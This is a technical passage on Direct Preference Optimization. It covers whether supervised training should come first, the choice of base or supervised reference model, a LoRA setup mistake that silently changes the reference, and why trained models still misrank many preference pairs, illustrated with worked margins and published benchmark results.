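### Adding a likelihood term to the loss

Instead of a separate supervised stage, developers can add the supervised objective to the DPO loss, with a coefficient λ that sets its strength:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

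The new term affects only the trained model and leaves the reference and its constants unchanged. It pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with constant strength, while the DPO gradient weakens as the relative margin grows. In the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, the term adds 2.3λ to the loss of the model that gives the chosen response a probability of only 0.1 and nothing to the loss of the model that always gives it, so the bad solution is no longer a minimum.

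*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which combine a ranking loss with a supervised term and use no reference model in the loss. RRHF applies the supervised term to the response with the highest reward. SLiC-HF applies it either to a response from the supervised training data or to the best of several responses generated by the supervised model, so the text to imitate doesn't have to come from the preference pairs.

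Recent results with Olmo 3 7B show how much the likelihood term can matter. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested a variant of DPO that learns from groups of eight responses, starting from the supervised instruction model. With a beta of 2 and no likelihood term, the model averaged 38.2 on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps and scored zero on all six by step 1,139. With the same beta and the term at full strength, it averaged 50.6 at step 500 and 46.5 at step 1,139. With the term and a beta of 10, the late decline was smaller, from 51.2 to 50.4. The run without the term used only the lowest beta, so a higher beta alone might have prevented some of the collapse. The results also may not apply to ordinary DPO.

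Because the term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, weak ones should cause the same problem as in a supervised stage, to a degree that depends on λ. Computing the term on different text, as SLiC-HF allows, would avoid this.

### Deciding whether to add the supervised stage

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service Tinker, still gives advice similar to the original recipe. It says the starting model should already be in-distribution with the preference data, and recommends either a light phase of supervised training first or collecting on-policy preferences. It suggests starting with a beta of 0.1. The guide's reference is typically the checkpoint from just before DPO, so the supervised phase would change the reference too. The guide doesn't explain how to tell whether a model is in-distribution, or warn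 about chosen responses that are worse than the model's own.

Developers can check both before training. To check quality, they can have the model answer a few hundred prompts from the preference data and compare its answers with the chosen responses. They can test math and code answers objectively. For other tasks, a person or a judge model can compare each pair of answers without knowing which is which, seeing them in both orders to cancel position bias.

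To check whether the chosen responses resemble what the model already produces, practitioners can compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives them, and the same average for answers sampled from the model itself. The comparison is necessary because even a typical long response has a very low total probability. If the model's own answers average −0.5 per token and the chosen responses −0.6, the total log-probabilities of 300-token responses differ by 30, which is modest. If the chosen responses average −1.5, the difference is 300, and the model would almost never produce them. A wrong chat template can also cause a gap like this, so it is worth ruling out first.

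| | Chosen responses about as probable as the model's own | Chosen responses much less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the model's own | Start DPO directly | Try light supervised training on them first |
| No better than the model's own | Start DPO directly, if the rejected responses are clearly worse | Avoid imitating them; prefer new pairs from the model itself |

The upper right cell is the situation Rafailov and colleagues designed the recipe for, and the lower row follows from the results of Geng and colleagues. Their weak pairs helped without a supervised stage, so a developer who can't generate new pairs might still try DPO on weak ones, preferably with responses from several models. These experiments don't provide a threshold for either comparison. When the answers are close, the safest test is to run DPO on a small subset with and without the supervised stage, tune beta separately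 for each run, and compare both with the original model.

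## Base model or supervised model as the reference

Developers can also skip supervised training and run DPO directly on a base model, which is then also the reference by default. Alternatively, they can start from the supervised model and use the base model as the reference. Although the reference is a base model in both cases, the two setups behave differently starting with the first training step.

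Take a pair whose margin is −5 under the base model and +15 under the supervised model. Supervised training has turned a misranked pair into a correctly ranked one. With a beta of 0.1, the four possible runs start like this:

| Initial model | Reference model | Relative margin | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Supervised | Supervised | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
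| Supervised | Base | 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Base | Supervised | −20 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

In most published comparisons, one run uses the base model as both the initial policy and the reference, and the other uses the supervised model for both. These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the initial policy.

### DPO directly on the base model

The best-known comparison is in *Zephyr*, for which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B in four ways. For supervised training they used about 200,000 conversations filtered from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO they used UltraFeedback. Each stage lasted one epoch. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The original version of AlpacaEval, used here, reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an older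 OpenAI model, with no correction for length.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| Supervised on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| Supervised on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback's chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| Supervised on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that models can't learn from the feedback at all without supervised training. The scores don't quite support that, because the comparison leaves out the base Mistral 7B, which may have scored even lower. They do show that the supervised stage accounts for most of the final quality. After that stage, DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 points on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval gain is well within the reported error.

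The paper's appendix includes sample answers that help explain the low scores. One MT-Bench question asks what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race. The model trained only with DPO gave the correct answer, in the same words as the model trained with both stages, but then repeatedly printed the markers that separate system, user and assistant turns. Its answer to the follow-up question was worse, and it printed the same markers afterward. So the model could produce a correct answer but hadn't learned the chat template, the fixed format that marks where each turn begins and ends.

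Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and datasets, one epoch of DPO and a beta of 0.1. On MT-Bench, DPO from the base model again did worse than supervised training alone. On most other benchmarks, it did better than supervised training followed by DPO:

| Benchmark | Supervised only | Supervised, then DPO | DPO only |
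|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 26.8 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 60.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.7 | 44.8 | 51.2 |
| Average of seven reasoning tests | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.6 |

(The paper prints an average of 65.64 for supervised training followed by DPO on the reasoning tests, but the seven scores beside it average 68.3.)

Differences between the benchmarks can explain much of this contradiction. On MT-Bench, a model has to write a complete answer in a conversation and then stop. The GSM8K prompts contain five worked examples, which show the expected format. MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reasoning tests are multiple-choice and scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, so it doesn't matter whether the model can end its turn.

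Saeidi and colleagues also left out the base model before any fine-tuning. The higher scores may therefore mean that DPO taught the base model something, or that supervised training on UltraChat lowered its scores, while DPO alone left them mostly intact. The second explanation would fit the experiments on weak chosen responses, where imitation made the model worse.

A third set of runs used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. DPO on this model reached 7.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.47 for more supervised training on UltraChat. DPO scored much higher on TruthfulQA (68.2 compared with 49.5) and lower on GSM8K (33.6 compared with 37.7). The MT-Bench problem did not appear, even though no UltraChat stage came before DPO. DPO seems to need a model that can already hold a conversation, regardless of which training gave it that ability.

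### The starting model or the reference

The form of the DPO loss suggests that the starting model causes most of the trouble, because the reference only sets the weight of each pair. When a run starts from its own reference, that weight depends on how far the pair's margin has moved since the start, so the base model's tendency to continue past the end of an answer doesn't affect it.

The loss also does little to correct this behavior. Both responses in a pair normally end with the same end-of-turn marker. DPO raises the marker's probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one, with the same weight, so the two updates largely cancel. The same goes for anything else the two responses share. Supervised training, by contrast, raises the marker's probability after every response in the data.

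If this account is right, a supervised reference wouldn't fix a run that starts from the base model. In the earlier example, it would raise the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.88, but it wouldn't change the direction of the step or the cancellation.

Saeidi and colleagues also tested two other methods that offer some evidence on this. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) has no reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) labels single responses as desirable or undesirable and, like DPO, compares the trained model with a reference. Models trained with either method directly from the base model scored about as well on MT-Bench as the supervised model. CPO's likelihood term teaches the format, which can explain its result. KTO's result is more surprising because it had the same initial model and reference as the failed DPO run. The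 base reference alone can't account for that failure, and the way KTO handles single responses must also matter.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of splitting a fixed amount of data between supervised and preference training, observed the format problem on a task that required step-by-step reasoning. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when the system message told it to reason in steps. Preference training from the base model produced some multistep answers but didn't teach the exact format or improve the results much. Across all tasks, smaller models gained little or nothing from preference training that started from the base model, while supervised training helped consistently.

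Even a very small amount of supervised data fixed the style. *Balancing the Budget* attributes the benefit partly to a more compatible reference, from which DPO doesn't have to move the model as far. But the supervised data also gave DPO a better initial model, which explains the result just as well.

Results from 2025 are mixed for DPO without supervised training in mathematics, even though the subject seems well suited to it because a program can check the final answers. *BPO* (2025) compared training methods for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five competition-level benchmarks. The supervised model had the highest average, 44.4, compared with 41.0 for the DPO model and 35.0 for the base model. DPO therefore gained 6.0 points if it started from the base model, or lost 3.4 if it started from the supervised model. On the AIME 2024 competition, the DPO model scored 6.7 percent and the base model 23.3 percent,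 but there were only 30 problems, so these scores represent two and seven correct answers.

Starting from a supervised model doesn't guarantee a gain in mathematics either. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO lowered one supervised model's score from 77.7 to 70.7 on GSM8K and from 28.2 to 24.8 on the harder MATH benchmark. For a stronger supervised model built on DeepSeekMath, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.3 on GSM8K and stayed at 51.7 on MATH.

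In a more recent study, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) propose a preference training method that needs less compute and use DPO as one of the baselines. They write that DPO alone often fails to beat a large supervised model and needs a supervised start to work well. This is the strongest claim among the studies, but it has the least direct evidence. The models in the table they discuss alongside it all start from supervised ones, so the table has no results for DPO without supervised training.

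The table does show the effect of DPO after supervised training. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.4 to 18.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.2 to 17.7 percent for Mistral 7B, averaged over three runs. On MT-Bench, which used only twenty questions per judge, it lowered Llama's score from 5.0 to 3.9 and Mistral's from 3.6 to 1.9. The two benchmarks give opposite results even on whether DPO helped these models, so the study is weak evidence about the choice of starting point.

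Feng and Pilanci also print sample answers from Llama 3.1 8B after DPO without supervised training. Asked what glucose does in the body, the model gave a sensible numbered list. Given the beginning of a film review, it replied as if a user had made a remark, and its first sentence was muddled. These answers look much better than Zephyr's samples, possibly because the pretraining data of newer base models contain more chat transcripts. But Feng and Pilanci cut every answer off at the same length, so we can't tell whether the model would have stopped on its own.

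The evidence favors the starting model as the main cause, but it is indirect. The decisive experiment would cover all four rows of the first table, tune beta separately for each run, and include the untrained base model as a baseline.

### What current recipes use

In documented recipes from 2025 and 2026, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the model DPO starts from, and that model has usually had supervised training. OffSeeker and Thinking Machines' guide both follow this pattern. Researchers mostly use a base model as the reference when they deliberately apply DPO to a base model, as in some runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*.

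*Olmo 3* follows the same order of stages, with supervised training first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its developers also tested leaving out DPO. Reinforcement learning improved both the supervised model and the DPO model, but the DPO model finished ahead more consistently. On some tests that were hard to improve further after DPO, such as AIME 2025, the supervised model nearly caught up but never came out ahead. DPO was therefore worth keeping in this recipe.

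### How the starting point changes the implicit rewards

Training software usually logs the average implicit reward of the chosen and the rejected responses. Both averages can fall during DPO, though someone new to the method might expect the chosen one to rise. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that the trends depend on whether supervised training came first. They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised training, DPO lowered the implicit rewards of both responses, while the gap between them grew. Without supervised training, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

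Their explanation uses the link between log ratios and KL divergence from the previous section. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

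The average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model starts at zero and has to fall once the trained model changes. If supervised training fitted the reference to the chosen responses, their implicit reward should fall too.

With a base reference, the average implicit reward is taken over text that the base model would produce. The chosen responses can be quite different from that text, so their implicit reward can rise. In the earlier example with three responses, the average at the optimum for the first reference is −0.27, while the best response has an implicit reward of 1.23.

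The reward curves in the Pythia experiment describe probabilities relative to two different references and don't measure the quality of the summaries, so rising chosen rewards in a run that starts from a base model don't show that it is going better than a run in which they fall. According to the paper, however, falling chosen rewards may have a drawback, since a shift of probability to responses outside the dataset could cause overfitting.

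### A supervised model measured against its base

When DPO starts from the supervised model but the reference is the base model, the implicit reward has two parts:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

When the base model is the reference, the loss counts both the change made by supervised training and the change made by DPO as progress on the preferences. The change made by supervised training stays fixed during DPO, while the change made by DPO starts at zero.

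In the pair from the beginning of this section, supervised training moved the margin from −5 to +15. If the base model is the reference, the relative margin is already 20 when DPO starts, and the gradient weight is σ(−2), or 0.12. With the supervised model as the reference, the weight wouldn't drop that low until the policy margin reached +35.

That may be reasonable for a pair that the model already ranks correctly. But the weight depends on how far supervised training moved the margin, regardless of whether the model now ranks the pair correctly. The following pairs, again with a beta of 0.1, show how the weight can fail to match the correctness of the ranking. With the supervised model as the reference, all four weights would start at 0.50.

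| Margin under the base model | Margin under the supervised model | Relative margin | Initial weight with the base reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +15 | +20 | 0.12 |
| −30 | −5 | +25 | 0.08 |
| +5 | −10 | −15 | 0.82 |
| +40 | +30 | −10 | 0.73 |

The model still prefers the wrong response in the pair that went from −30 to −5, but that pair gets the lowest weight because supervised training improved it so much. The pair that went from +40 to +30 gets a high weight even though the model still ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The base reference is most useful for the pair that went from +5 to −10, because supervised training made the model prefer the wrong response and DPO now gives that pair the highest weight.

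With the base model as the reference, DPO can partly undo supervised training when annotators disagree. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the chosen response, 30 percent prefer the other, and the data contain both preferences in that proportion. The loss is then lowest when σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) equals 0.7, which at a beta of 0.1 means a relative margin of about 8.5. If the supervised model is the reference, the target policy margin is 15 + 8.5, or 23.5. If the base model is the reference, the target is −5 + 8.5, or 3.5, so DPO would reduce the supervised model's margin from 15 to 3.5 even though most annotators prefer the chosen response.

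Some developers might want this, for instance if they suspect that supervised training made the model overconfident. They can't tell from the experiments above whether it would work, because the runs that started from a base model also used that model as the reference.

### How adapters can expose the base model

Developers can also end up with this arrangement by accident when they use low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until it is trained. Feng and Pilanci used adapters in all their DPO runs, which let them train models of up to 8 billion parameters on one 40 GB GPU.

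Adapters are especially convenient for DPO because one copy of the model can serve as both the model being trained and the reference. Training uses the model with the adapter switched on, and switching it off leaves only the frozen weights W as the reference. This works as intended if W contains the supervised model.

If the supervised stage also used an adapter, the supervised model is the base weights plus that adapter. If the developer then continues to train the same adapter with DPO, switching it off to compute the reference removes the supervised training along with the preference training. The reference is then the base model, although the run started from the supervised one. The code runs without crashing, so the mistake is easy to miss.

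The documentation for the TRL library has described three remedies:

- Load two full copies of the model with the supervised adapter attached, and freeze one as the reference. This is simple, but an 8B model takes about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, so a second copy is expensive.
- Merge the supervised adapter into the base weights and add a new adapter for DPO. Switching off the new adapter then leaves the supervised model. If the supervised stage used a quantized base model, one with its weights stored at reduced precision, the adapter has learned to work with those rounded weights. Merging it into the original weights gives a slightly different model, so it is better to convert the quantized weights back to higher precision first and merge the adapter into those.
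- Load the supervised adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other frozen. The software switches between them. The extra memory is only the size of an adapter, and no merging is necessary.

TRL can also compute the reference log probabilities for the whole dataset before training, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. This alone doesn't solve the problem, because the supervised adapter has to be enabled during that computation.

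A developer can catch the mistake at the first step, before the weights change. If the reference matches the initial model, the implicit rewards of both responses are zero for every pair, apart from small numerical differences, and the standard DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With the base model as the reference, the example pair would start with a reward margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Checking the rewards of individual pairs is safer than checking the average loss, because pairs that supervised training moved in opposite directions can partly offset each other.

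## When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Supervised training corrects some of the base model's misranked pairs and creates others, so many pairs are misranked whether the base model or the supervised model serves as the reference. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of ten common reference models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Accuracy was low on almost every preference dataset they tried.

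They also fine-tuned several base models on the chosen responses, which barely changed the models' ranking accuracy. This didn't surprise them, because such training includes no information about how the chosen response compares with the rejected one. The supervised stage that Rafailov and colleagues proposed may therefore make the chosen responses more probable but leave most misranked pairs misranked.

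Preference training didn't fix the problem either. The table shows how four released models rank the responses in comparisons from AlpacaFarm, first by each response's total probability and then by its average log-probability per token.

| Model | Ranking accuracy by total probability | By average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 40% | 54% |
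| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% |

Accuracy based on total log-probability falls below the 50 percent expected by chance, largely because chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers the total. If both responses average a log-probability of −0.6 per token and the chosen one is 50 tokens longer, the margin is −30 from length alone. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but accuracy is then only slightly better than chance.

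### How low the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues worked out how far the DPO loss on a pair has to fall before the model ranks it correctly. The ranking is correct once the policy margin reaches zero, at which point the relative margin equals −Δ_ref. Putting this value into the loss gives the threshold

$$\mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When training starts from the reference, every pair begins with a loss of 0.69. The thresholds vary enormously:

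| Reference margin | Threshold at beta 0.1 | Threshold at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 2.13 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| −20 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| −100 | 0.00005 | 0.31 |

At a beta of 0.1, the loss on a pair with a reference margin of −50 has to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value before the model ranks the pair correctly. On a pair with a margin of +20, the loss could triple and the ranking would still be correct. A falling average loss is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

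The threshold comes from arithmetic alone, and a loss of 0.007 might still be easy to reach. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily over five epochs. But at the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially misranked. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

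The hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones. This fits the formula, since long responses can have larger margins. The easy pairs also had less ambiguous labels. All these runs used a single dataset, and the results may differ with shorter responses or clearer preferences.

### Ranking by reward and by probability

A DPO model can rank the two responses in a pair by implicit reward, which compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, or by plain probability, which ignores the reference. Liu and colleagues measured both on the UltraFeedback validation set, using the runs with different values of beta described earlier.

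| Beta | Mistral 7B, by implicit reward | Tulu 2 7B, by implicit reward | Mistral 7B, by probability | Tulu 2 7B, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 77.3% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

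With the usual beta of 0.1, the Mistral model ranked 71.8 percent of the pairs correctly by implicit reward but only 49.5 percent by probability. It had usually moved toward the chosen response relative to the reference, but in about half the pairs it hadn't moved enough to make that response the more probable one. Lowering beta hardly changed the accuracy by implicit reward but steadily raised the accuracy by probability, because a low beta lets the model move much farther from the reference.

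Lowering beta until the model ranks most pairs correctly can make its responses worse. Among the same DPO runs, Mistral had its highest ranking accuracy by probability and its lowest AlpacaEval 2 score at a beta of 0.005. Tulu ranked 68 percent of the pairs correctly at that setting but produced degenerate text.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they trained Pythia 2.8B for one epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each stage. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved farther from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They then trained nine models with the reference margin multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2, and the two measures agreed better when the factor was larger. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages general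 writing ability, most of which the model acquired in pretraining.

A language model in use samples one token at a time rather than comparing finished responses, and the probability of any particular long response is practically zero. Training the model to rank a pair's chosen response above its rejected one may make similar good responses more common, or it may only make that one rejected response less likely. Ranking accuracy helps explain what DPO does to its training pairs, but Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend it as a measure of model quality.

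### When the ideal model also ranks a pair wrongly

So far, the misranked pairs could be a failure of training. But the RLHF optimum from which the DPO loss derives can rank a pair wrongly too. Taking logarithms of the optimum for the chosen and the rejected response and subtracting gives its policy margin:

$$\Delta^{*}=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The optimum ranks the pair correctly only if this sum is positive, which requires

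$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

With a reward gap of 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88 percent of annotators pick the chosen response. For the optimal policy to prefer that response too, the reference margin must be above −2 if beta is 1, but only above −20 if beta is 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy margin for several references, all with this reward gap.

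| Reference margin | Optimum at beta 1 | Optimum at beta 0.1 | Optimum at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | +17 | +197 |
| −15 | −13 | +5 | +185 |
| −30 | −28 | −10 | +170 |
| −100 | −98 | −80 | +100 |

The misranked pair in the three-response example at the start had a reference margin of −4.5, so its ranking didn't flip at a beta of 1, but it would flip easily at a beta of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues express the same condition in terms of annotator agreement. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, the reward gap is log(α/(1−α)). At a beta of 0.1, a preference held by 60 percent of annotators can flip reference margins down to about −4, and one held by 90 percent can flip margins down to about −22. They then calculated how accurately the four released models would have ranked the AlpacaFarm pairs after perfect training on the true preferences. Ranking by total probability,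 the median accuracy over a range of beta values was 93 percent for Gemma and 99 percent for the others, compared with actual accuracies of 40 to 42 percent. By this calculation, the reference model accounts for only a small part of the shortfall, and most of it comes from training that stops far from the optimum.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, reached a much more pessimistic estimate. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference on a version of UltraFeedback, with a beta of 0.1, and found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated the condition. The two estimates differ mainly in the size of the reward gaps. When annotators were unanimous, α = 1 would have implied an infinite gap, so Chen and colleagues used a value just below 1, which still gives a large gap. In Yang and colleagues' calculation, the reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20,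 so the gap averaged about 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the better response only 50.5 percent of the time with a gap that small.

The rewards in that calculation were probably on a different scale, in which case 45.5 percent is close to the share of misranked pairs. Their later measurements support this reading. For three deliberately damaged references, the share of pairs that violated the condition was at most 0.3 points below the share of misranked pairs, so the reward term let almost none of the misranked pairs satisfy the condition.

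Yang and colleagues also report that the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, which makes a rough correction possible. If the margins were normally distributed and every pair had a reward gap of 2, about 30 percent of pairs would violate the condition at a beta of 0.1 and practically none would at 0.01. The real distribution may have longer tails and the gaps surely vary, but the share of violations still depends heavily on beta and on how strong the preferences are.

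### Gradients that fade too early

Yuan and colleagues describe how a reference model that prefers the rejected response slows training. The gradient weight of a pair shrinks as the relative margin (the policy margin minus the reference margin) grows, even while the policy margin is still negative, an effect they call premature satisfaction. In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The relative margin is 2, so the weight has dropped from 0.50 to σ(−2), or 0.119, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

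However, a beta of 1 is ten times the usual value. With the same margins and a beta of 0.1, the weight is σ(−0.2), or 0.45, only 10% below its initial value. With a beta of 0.01, the change would be negligible.

The effect becomes serious when the margins are as large as those of real responses. For a pair with a reference margin of −50 whose policy margin has reached −30, the weight at a beta of 0.1 is again 0.119. The weight when a pair's ranking flips is σ(βΔ_ref). At a beta of 0.1, that is 0.43 for a reference margin of −3 but only 0.007 for one of −50, so the second pair has almost no influence on training by the time its ranking is about to change. At a beta of 0.01, its weight at the flip would still be 0.38. Early fading is therefore a problem when responses are long and beta is fairly high, which helps explain why Liu and colleagues saw ranking accuracy rise as beta fell.

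Yuan and colleagues tested whether a better reference model reduces misranking. They computed the reference margins of all UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, a supervised model trained on UltraChat, and that supervised model after further training with SimPO, a preference method without a reference model. Margins were generally higher under the stronger references, which misranked fewer pairs, but the SimPO-trained model still misranked about 45 percent. SimPO trains on average log-probabilities per token, whereas these margins use totals, so some of the remaining errors may again be an effect of length.

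### Clipping the reference margin

Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, instead changes the loss for misranked pairs only. It replaces every negative reference margin with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)\Big]$$

Pairs that the reference ranks correctly are treated as in DPO. For a pair that the reference misranks, the weight now depends only on the policy margin, and it stays above one half until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

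Yuan and colleagues compared the two losses in otherwise identical runs. Both started from the supervised Llama 3 8B, used it as the reference and trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The final share of held-out pairs ranked correctly by probability was 55.9 percent with DPO and 60.4 percent with clipping. In a direct comparison on AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred the model trained with clipping 55.9 percent of the time. (That this equals DPO's ranking accuracy is a coincidence.)

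These runs used a beta of 0.01, at which early fading should be mild. For a pair with a reference margin of −50, clipping raises the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the weight when the policy starts to prefer the chosen response from 0.38 to 0.50. So except for the most extreme pairs, clipping moderately increased the influence of misranked pairs whose gradients were not close to vanishing. The experiment supports giving misranked pairs more weight, but it doesn't show that premature satisfaction limited DPO's performance.

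Adding a likelihood term for the chosen responses had less effect than clipping. With the best coefficient found, 0.03, ranking accuracy rose only to 56.3 percent, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3 to 26.1 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for clipping alone.

The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO, comes from a version of HyPO that also uses the SimPO-trained model as the reference and whose loss requires an additional margin of 10 on every pair, which Yuan and colleagues call a home advantage. Their ablation on Llama 3 8B separates the effects of HyPO and these two additions, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

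| Loss and reference | From the supervised model | From the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| Clipping only | 28.8% | |
| Clipping and home advantage | 29.3% | 45.3% |
| Clipping and better reference | 33.2% | 47.4% |
| All three | 34.7% | 49.5% |

For the supervised model, clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points, the better reference adds 4.4, and the home advantage contributes the remaining 1.5. The table has no run with the better reference but without clipping, so it can't show whether the two gains are independent, or whether using the better reference alone would give most of the benefit.

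The full method also beat DPO on Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored below DPO in mathematics. On GSM8K, the supervised Llama 3 8B scored 50.3 before preference training, 54.7 after DPO and 49.7 after HyPO. For the Instruct model, the scores were 74.8, 73.5 and 70.3. The reference model could be part of the cause, since models trained with SimPO also scored below the DPO models on this test.

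One other result casts doubt on clipping. Yang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B Instruct as a baseline for their own method. Clipping got a length-controlled win rate of 23.9 percent, 10.1 points below their method's 34.0. With an older judge model, standard DPO had scored 25.1 percent, only 1.5 points below their method's 26.6. Clipping may therefore have done worse than DPO in their setup, but they didn't report DPO's score under the newer judge. Until another group compares the two losses directly, the only evidence of a gain from clipping comes from the group that proposed it.

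### Whether DPO assumes a well-ranked reference

Yang and colleagues argue that misranked pairs are a theoretical problem for DPO as well as a practical one. They claim that DPO's derivation assumes, without stating it, that the RLHF optimum always gives the better response a higher probability. Where the flip condition fails, they say, DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives, so the equivalence that Rafailov and colleagues proved holds only when the reference model ranks responses well enough.

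We can test the claim on the misranked pair from the first example, with a reference margin of −4.5, a reward gap of 2 and a beta of 1. The condition fails, and the RLHF optimum has a policy margin of −2.5, as found earlier. If the data record many annotators' choices and 88 percent favor the better response, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) equals 0.88. This gives a relative margin of 2 and a policy margin of −2.5, the same as the RLHF optimum, so both methods rank the pair wrongly.

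The substitution holds whatever the sign of the optimal margin, as Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix. They still argue that the DPO loss always rewards a larger policy margin, and so drives it toward infinity, while the RLHF optimum stays at −2.5. The margin does grow this way when the data contain a single verdict per pair, but that also happens when the reference ranks the responses correctly. If the reference margin were +4.5, the RLHF optimum under the true rewards would be 6.5, and one-sided data would still drive the DPO margin toward infinity.

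This overshoot even helps with a misranked pair, because a large enough margin puts the chosen response first. It also isn't unique to DPO. A sufficiently flexible reward model fitted to the same one-sided verdicts would widen its reward gap without limit, and RLHF would optimize for that reward. The two methods therefore still share a target once the flip condition is met, but few developers would want that target, because the penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the preference.

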